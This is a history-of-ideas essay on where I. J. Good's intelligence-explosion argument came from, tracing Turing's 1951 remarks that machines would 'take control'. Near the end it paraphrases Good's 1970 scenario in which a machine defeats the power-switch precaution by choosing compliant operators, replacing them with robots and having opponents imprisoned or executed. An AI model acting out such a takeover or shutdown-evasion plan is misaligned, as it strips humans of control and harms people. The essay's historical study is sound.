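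The other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, dates from about the same year. Turing gave it on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC made in Manchester for its Home Service. Most of it is about how to educate a machine. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. The machine would keep an indexed record of everything it had said, heard and played, and would choose what to do by looking up similar situations and how they had turned out. Since it would have no hands or feet and no need to eat, Turing expected it to spend most of its time on games such as chess and Go.

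At the end he assumed "for the sake of argument" that such machines were possible and considered the consequences. Intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs. Their fear would probably be mistaken, because people would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," Turing concluded, in the way described in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*. In that 1872 satire, the people of a remote country have destroyed their machines because a scholar persuaded them that machines were evolving faster than people and would come to rule them.

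### Machines that improve themselves

Turing did not describe a machine designing a better machine in any of these texts. He came closest in some remarks about programs. In a 1947 lecture on the ACE, he divided its staff into "masters", who would write its instructions, and "servants", who would feed it cards, and predicted that the computer would in time take over the work of both. He also wanted a machine that could learn from experience, and noted that it could do so by altering its own instructions. In 1950 he wrote that a machine could help write its own programs, predict the effects of changes to its own structure, and modify its programs to serve some purpose better. In the *'51 Society* talk he thought that a well-educated machine would probably look into its own rule for weighing conflicting experience and arrive at a much more sophisticated one.

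Turing anticipated part of Good's later argument, since a machine that rewrites its own programs is improving itself. He did not go on to argue that a better machine would also be a better designer and so produce a still better machine. In his comparison with evolution, a human experimenter chooses the changes. If a machine did that job, each generation could help to improve the next, but Turing did not suggest this. He said that machines would soon outstrip people because they would not die and could learn from each other.

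### Forecast or provocation

Later writers disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks on machines taking control. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2012), lists the *'51 Society* talk in a timeline of early ideas about catastrophic risk from AI, as a statement that machines could take over soon after becoming intelligent. He credits Good with the mechanism of the intelligence explosion. Copeland calls the same passage "comic-strip stuff", but adds that it shows how well Turing grasped the potential of computers when only tiny ones existed. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as "gentle mockery" of people who panic about machines, though with a serious side.

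*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) argues that the remarks satirize intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power, and that Turing also believed what he said about the machines. Gonçalves shows that Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951. In a 1948 report, for example, Turing wrote that people were unwilling to admit a rival in intellectual power, and that intellectuals had "more to lose". In June 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said publicly that no machine could write a sonnet out of felt emotion. Turing told *The Times* that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. Denis Williams, a friend from King's College, recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled".

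The texts support much of this. In the 1947 lecture, Turing joked that the "masters" might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and well-chosen gibberish. His remarks about the transmigration of souls and about intellectuals kept busy trying to understand the machines are plainly teasing. Robin Gandy, a close friend, remembered Turing reading parts of the 1950 paper aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle.

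The May broadcast is much harder to take as a joke. In its closing remarks, Turing doesn't make fun of intellectuals. He compares two dangers, gives an outside date for one of them and says that it is worth some anxiety. However, he forecasts there that machines may surpass people, and the harm he names is to human pride. He doesn't say that the power switch would fail. He says that machines would take control only in the *'51 Society* talk, where he starts from an assumption, gets from intelligence to control in a couple of sentences and refers the audience to a satirical novel. He probably meant it, since he hedges it like someone trying to be accurate ("it seems probable", "at some stage"), but he hardly argued for it.

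Gonçalves goes beyond the texts in claiming that Turing's machines, each educated by an individual owner, would help to distribute power in society. Max Newman did remember Turing imagining proud owners who would repeat the funny things their machines had said that morning. But this is slight evidence for a political programme, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of machines taking control. Gonçalves also applies Turing's phrase "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams" to the whole project, but in the 1950 paper it refers only to machines that help to write and modify their own programs.

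### What Good could have read or heard

Turing's boldest statements were the hardest to find in print.

| Text | First audience | First printed |
|---|---|---|
| Lecture on the ACE | London Mathematical Society, February 1947 | 1986 |
| *Intelligent Machinery* | National Physical Laboratory (internal report), 1948 | 1968 |
| Reply to Jefferson | Readers of *The Times*, 11 June 1949 | 1949 |
| *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* | Readers of *Mind*, October 1950 | 1950 |
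| "Can Digital Computers Think?" | BBC Third Programme, 15 May 1951 | 1999 |
| *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* | BBC Home Service, about 1951 | 1959 |

Good first described the intelligence explosion in a lecture at IBM on 17 December 1958, which the company printed in June 1959 as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He could have read Turing's *Mind* paper, with its child machine and atomic pile, at any time in the eight years before the lecture. He could also have heard either of Turing's broadcasts, but no evidence shows that he did, and no recordings survive.

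The passage about machines taking control reached print in 1959, when Turing's mother, Sara, included the *'51 Society* talk, with some errors, in her biography of her son. Good may have learned of it earlier from her. He answered her request for recollections of Turing in late 1956, and King's College, Cambridge, holds eight more items of their correspondence from November 1957 to May 1958, mainly about the writing and publication of the book. The catalogue does not mention the talk, so this is only a possibility.

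Good drafted his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. The biography containing Turing's prediction had by then been out for about four years. The 1948 report and Turing's May broadcast were still unpublished. Good could have known of the broadcast's remarks about switching off the power only if he had listened to the talk, seen a script or heard the point from Turing himself.

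## Where Good's intelligence explosion argument came from

Good set out the argument in a single paragraph of his 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. Good wrote that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

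Most of the argument follows from the definition, because a machine that outdoes every person at every intellectual activity must also outdo them at designing machines. But a large team would probably build the first one, and a machine could be cleverer than any one person without being a better designer than the team. The explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. If each machine is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, capability grows 2.6-fold in ten generations and has no upper limit. If the gain starts at 10 per cent but halves each time, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Good gave no reason to expect the first pattern rather than the second.

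In August 1962, the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden said on British television that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, because it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought that if people could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He expected most of the difficulty to be in reaching the intelligence of an ape.

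The condition about docility is much less developed. Good did not explain how to make a machine docile, and people would have to trust the machine before they could rely on its advice about controlling it.

### Earlier versions

Good's idea of an intelligence explosion first appears on the last page of the lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He said that once people had a machine that was "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good thought it was important to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

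He also expected little warning, because he thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". The world would then pass quickly from having no very good machines to having many exceedingly good ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a useful artificial brain was twenty years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant some time between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

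Good returned to the subject in "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence", an essay in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), which he edited as an anthology of half-formed ideas. The film-maker James Barrat quotes a passage from the essay in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good wrote that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, because their existence would cause problems. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the low-grade robots they designed would put people out of work.

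Good drafted the 1965 paper in 1963, building on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963. He replaced "good enough" with a definition that implies the machine is a skilled designer. He also changed his approach to safety, relying on the machine to tell people how to control it rather than on people to give the machines the right aim, as he had in 1958.

Good cited three of his own works for the sentence about the explosion: the IBM lecture, the 1962 essay and his 1951 review of a book by the physicist Douglas Hartree. He therefore traced at least part of the idea back to 1951. But the sentence contains two claims, that machines would design better machines and that they would leave human intelligence behind, and the review may have supported only the second. The review begins on page 107 of that year's volume of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, so it probably came out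 after Turing's *Mind* paper of October 1950 and before Turing's broadcast of May 1951.

### The case for Turing

That early date supports the case for Turing's influence. By 1951 he and Good had known each other for ten years and had talked and written to each other about machine intelligence, and the perceptron did not yet exist.

Several of Good's later ideas also resemble Turing's. Turing wanted to build a child machine and educate it by reward and punishment. In the IBM lecture, Good asked whether a newborn baby, and then a machine, would learn to tell squares from circles if rewarded for right answers and punished for wrong ones. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to learn much as a child does. He also wanted it to understand ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it rapidly. Turing had wanted his child machine to take instructions in a symbolic language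 for the same reason.

Good's ideas match Turing's most closely on evolution. In 1958, Good argued that artificial brains might come fairly soon because natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", while people could control artificial selection intelligently. Turing had given the same reason in 1950 for hoping that an experimenter would find a good child machine faster than evolution could.

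Turing's comparison of a mind to an atomic pile may also have influenced Good. Good wrote of an "explosion" and a "critical size" in 1958, and in 1965 he used the phrase "cerebral atomic reactor" for a brain in which activity could spread until it filled the whole cortex. But chain reactions were widely known by then, and Good's explosion was about machines building machines, whereas Turing had described ideas multiplying in one mind.

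Together, these resemblances make it likely that Good had read or heard Turing's views on how to build and teach a thinking machine. They are much weaker evidence that Good's intelligence explosion argument came from Turing, because none of them concerns a machine that designs a better machine.

### The perceptron, Hebb and science fiction

Good told Banks that two other sources, the perceptron and a 1949 book by the psychologist Donald Hebb, "provoked" him to write the 1965 paper. He also said that he had made the first evaluation of the perceptron at IBM's request.

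Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, developed the perceptron. In it, a grid of sensory points sends signals through random connections to a layer of "association units", which drive the machine's responses. In the simplest version, a unit with value v, x active excitatory inputs and y active inhibitory ones gives an output of (x − y)v. The experimenter trains the machine by raising the value of the units that contributed to a correct response.

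Good was not very impressed by Rosenblatt's work. Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and Good could find no proper report of his experiments, only a rumour that Rosenblatt's machine could distinguish squares from circles. Good listed Rosenblatt's contributions, starting with his choice of a good name and the publicity he got. He thought the general approach was reasonable, but he expected an efficient intelligent machine to combine partly random networks with an ordinary computer.

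Hebb had more influence on the content of the 1965 paper. He had suggested that a single element of consciousness corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that keep one another active for up to half a second. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds after the assembly has broken up. They help determine which assembly fires next, so one thought leads to another. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons that worked roughly like this.

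Good's remark to Banks therefore explains the paper as a whole better than it explains the intelligence explosion argument. He gave twenty pages to assemblies and subassemblies and only four to ultraintelligent machines and their value. The argument would work just as well for a machine without artificial neurons.

Barrat suggests a more direct connection: evaluating a machine that could learn led Good to imagine one that made itself cleverer, and so became better at making itself cleverer. Barrat wrongly dates the evaluation to 1960 and the idea to two years later, but the lecture gives his suggestion some support. In it, Good defined learning as changing a procedure in the light of experience so that it tends to improve. The method of making these changes is itself a procedure, of "type II", which a system could also learn to improve, "and so on". Good did not connect these successive improvements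 with the explosion eight pages later. Turing had also imagined a machine that revised its own rule for learning, in the *'51 Society* talk.

Science fiction is the third source. Good thought it curious that people so seldom made his point outside it. He recalled a story, which he did not name, about a machine that could design a better one but refused because it did not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could instead improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

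Fiction had also dealt with Good's remedy. lukeprog lists Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to serve people and guard them from harm interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. There is no evidence that Good had read the story, but it describes a danger in "the aim of serving human beings" that he did not discuss in 1958.

### Machines that design machines

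Two Americans came closer than Turing to the central step in Good's argument. The mathematician John von Neumann lectured in Illinois in 1949 on automata that build other automata. lukeprog quotes him as saying that an automaton below a "critical size" could produce only simpler ones, but that above this size the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described von Neumann's proposal for a machine that could assemble a copy of itself from parts around it. McCulloch added that such a machine could learn, and so "could make other machines better adapted to its environment".

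Von Neumann used both terms that Good would use in 1958, the explosion and the critical size. Good knew some of von Neumann's and McCulloch's work, and cited both men in the lecture on other subjects, such as how to get reliable results from unreliable components. But von Neumann's Illinois lectures were not published until 1966, and there is no evidence that Good had heard of their contents. The two men's reasoning also differed from Good's. Von Neumann was concerned with complexity and McCulloch with adaptation to surroundings, and neither said in these passages that a more intelligent machine would be a better designer, or that people would fall behind.

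Turing described machines that could rewrite their own programs, but he left the design of better machines to a human experimenter. Good gave that job to the machine, and all the written evidence indicates that this step was his rather than Turing's. Von Neumann had already described machines producing better machines, and a science fiction writer had joked about the idea, so it was not wholly new. Good's own contribution was to treat designing machines as one more intellectual skill, so that each gain in intelligence would make the next one easier.

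### Turing's statistics in the 1965 paper

Good did not name Turing in either the IBM lecture or the 1965 paper, although the paper has more than a hundred references, 29 of them to his own work. He also credited unpublished remarks, mentioning Newman's private comment in 1946 that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper", and an estimate that someone had offered aloud at a meeting. Secrecy would not have stopped him from naming Turing, since he had already thanked Turing in his 1950 book and his 1953 paper without mentioning codebreaking.

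The 1965 paper is full of ideas that Good had certainly learned from Turing. Good treated remembering as a problem of weighing evidence. A few clues bring a name to mind, much as a few index terms pick out a document in a library. To choose between two documents, a machine should start with the prior log-odds and add the weight of evidence from each index term. This is the Hut 8 scoring rule, and it works only if the clues are independent. Good proposed adding further terms to the sum for clues that overlap or reinforce one another, and credited the brain's "magical proficiency" in recall largely to its skill in handling such clues.

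He even proposed weight of evidence as a measure of meaning. Suppose that someone hears a statement s, and that A is a thought that might come next. To a first approximation, Good represented the meaning of s by the values, for every possible A, of

log [P(A if the person hears that s is true) ÷ P(A if the person hears that s is false)]

Suppose a person who is told that it is raining thinks next of an umbrella with probability 0.2, and the same person told that it is dry does so with probability 0.02. The ratio is 10, so the weight of evidence is 10 decibans. Good considered comparing the first probability with the probability when the person is told nothing. He rejected this because the result would depend on how strongly the person already believed the statement, and belief should have little to do with meaning.

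Good also described estimating the probability of events that have never occurred as one of the main difficulties in the theory of recall. He expected such probabilities to matter to intelligence, which some people define as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. A vocabulary of 30,000 words yields about 450 million pairs, far too many for any sample of language to cover. A person who has never encountered "ferry" and "fare" together can still see that they are related in the same way as "bus" and "fare", but a machine that relied only on counts could not.

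Good took this problem from Turing, who had faced a similar one with the three-letter groups in Hut 8. Turing's formula estimates the total probability of all the unseen items but cannot distinguish one unseen item from another, which the ferry example requires. Good instead proposed looking for "clumps" of words that appear alongside the same other words. A machine that had grouped ferries with buses could then apply information about bus fares to ferries.

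Good referred readers to his 1950 book and his 1956 paper on the terminology of information theory for the term "weight of evidence". He did not name Turing in the 1965 paper even for ideas he had credited to him elsewhere, so the lack of credit for the intelligence explosion argument is weak evidence that Turing had no part in it. The statistical ideas don't show that Turing had a part in it either, because they concern how the first ultraintelligent machine might think and the explosion argument does not use them.

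### Survival or extinction

In 1951 Turing expected machines to take control at some stage. Good opened his 1965 paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," but gave little support for this claim. He thought the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as problems it created itself.

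Good was less confident than this opening implies. He took an economist's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. Both men thought that machines might displace people, but Turing proposed no programme, while Good wanted someone to build the machine soon.

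Good's worries soon became more specific. *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. It also discussed turning off the power, a precaution Turing had mentioned in his May broadcast. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good attributed the suggestion to "some people" and explained how it might fail. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots, have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and eventually have them imprisoned or executed. "Some people" may have included Turing, but many others could have thought of the power switch. Good described how an intelligent machine could gain control, which Turing had said almost nothing about.

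In a 1998 biography of himself, written in the third person, Good said he had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. The IEEE Computer Society, which gave him its Computer Pioneer Award that year, had asked him for the biography, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. After Good's death, Leslie Pendleton, his assistant and friend since 1980, told Barrat from memory that Good had changed his mind. She later gave Barrat a copy of the biography from Good's papers.

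In it, Good recalled that during the Cold War he had written the sentence about survival, and said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that, because of international competition, people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. The passage is known through Barrat, who makes mistakes elsewhere about Good's life, such as putting him in "Hut 18". But here Barrat was quoting from a document he had, and Pendleton's recollection supports the passage.

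Good's change of mind was smaller than Barrat suggests by calling it a U-turn. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1958, and in 1970 he had described a world in which machines carried on after people had died out. By 1998 he thought the bad outcome more likely and no longer believed that anyone could hold the machines back.

This brought him close to Turing, who had predicted that machines would take control because they did not die and could learn from one another. Good instead expected them to take control because rival countries would not stop building them. He ended up more pessimistic than Turing, who did not say in 1951 that people would die out.
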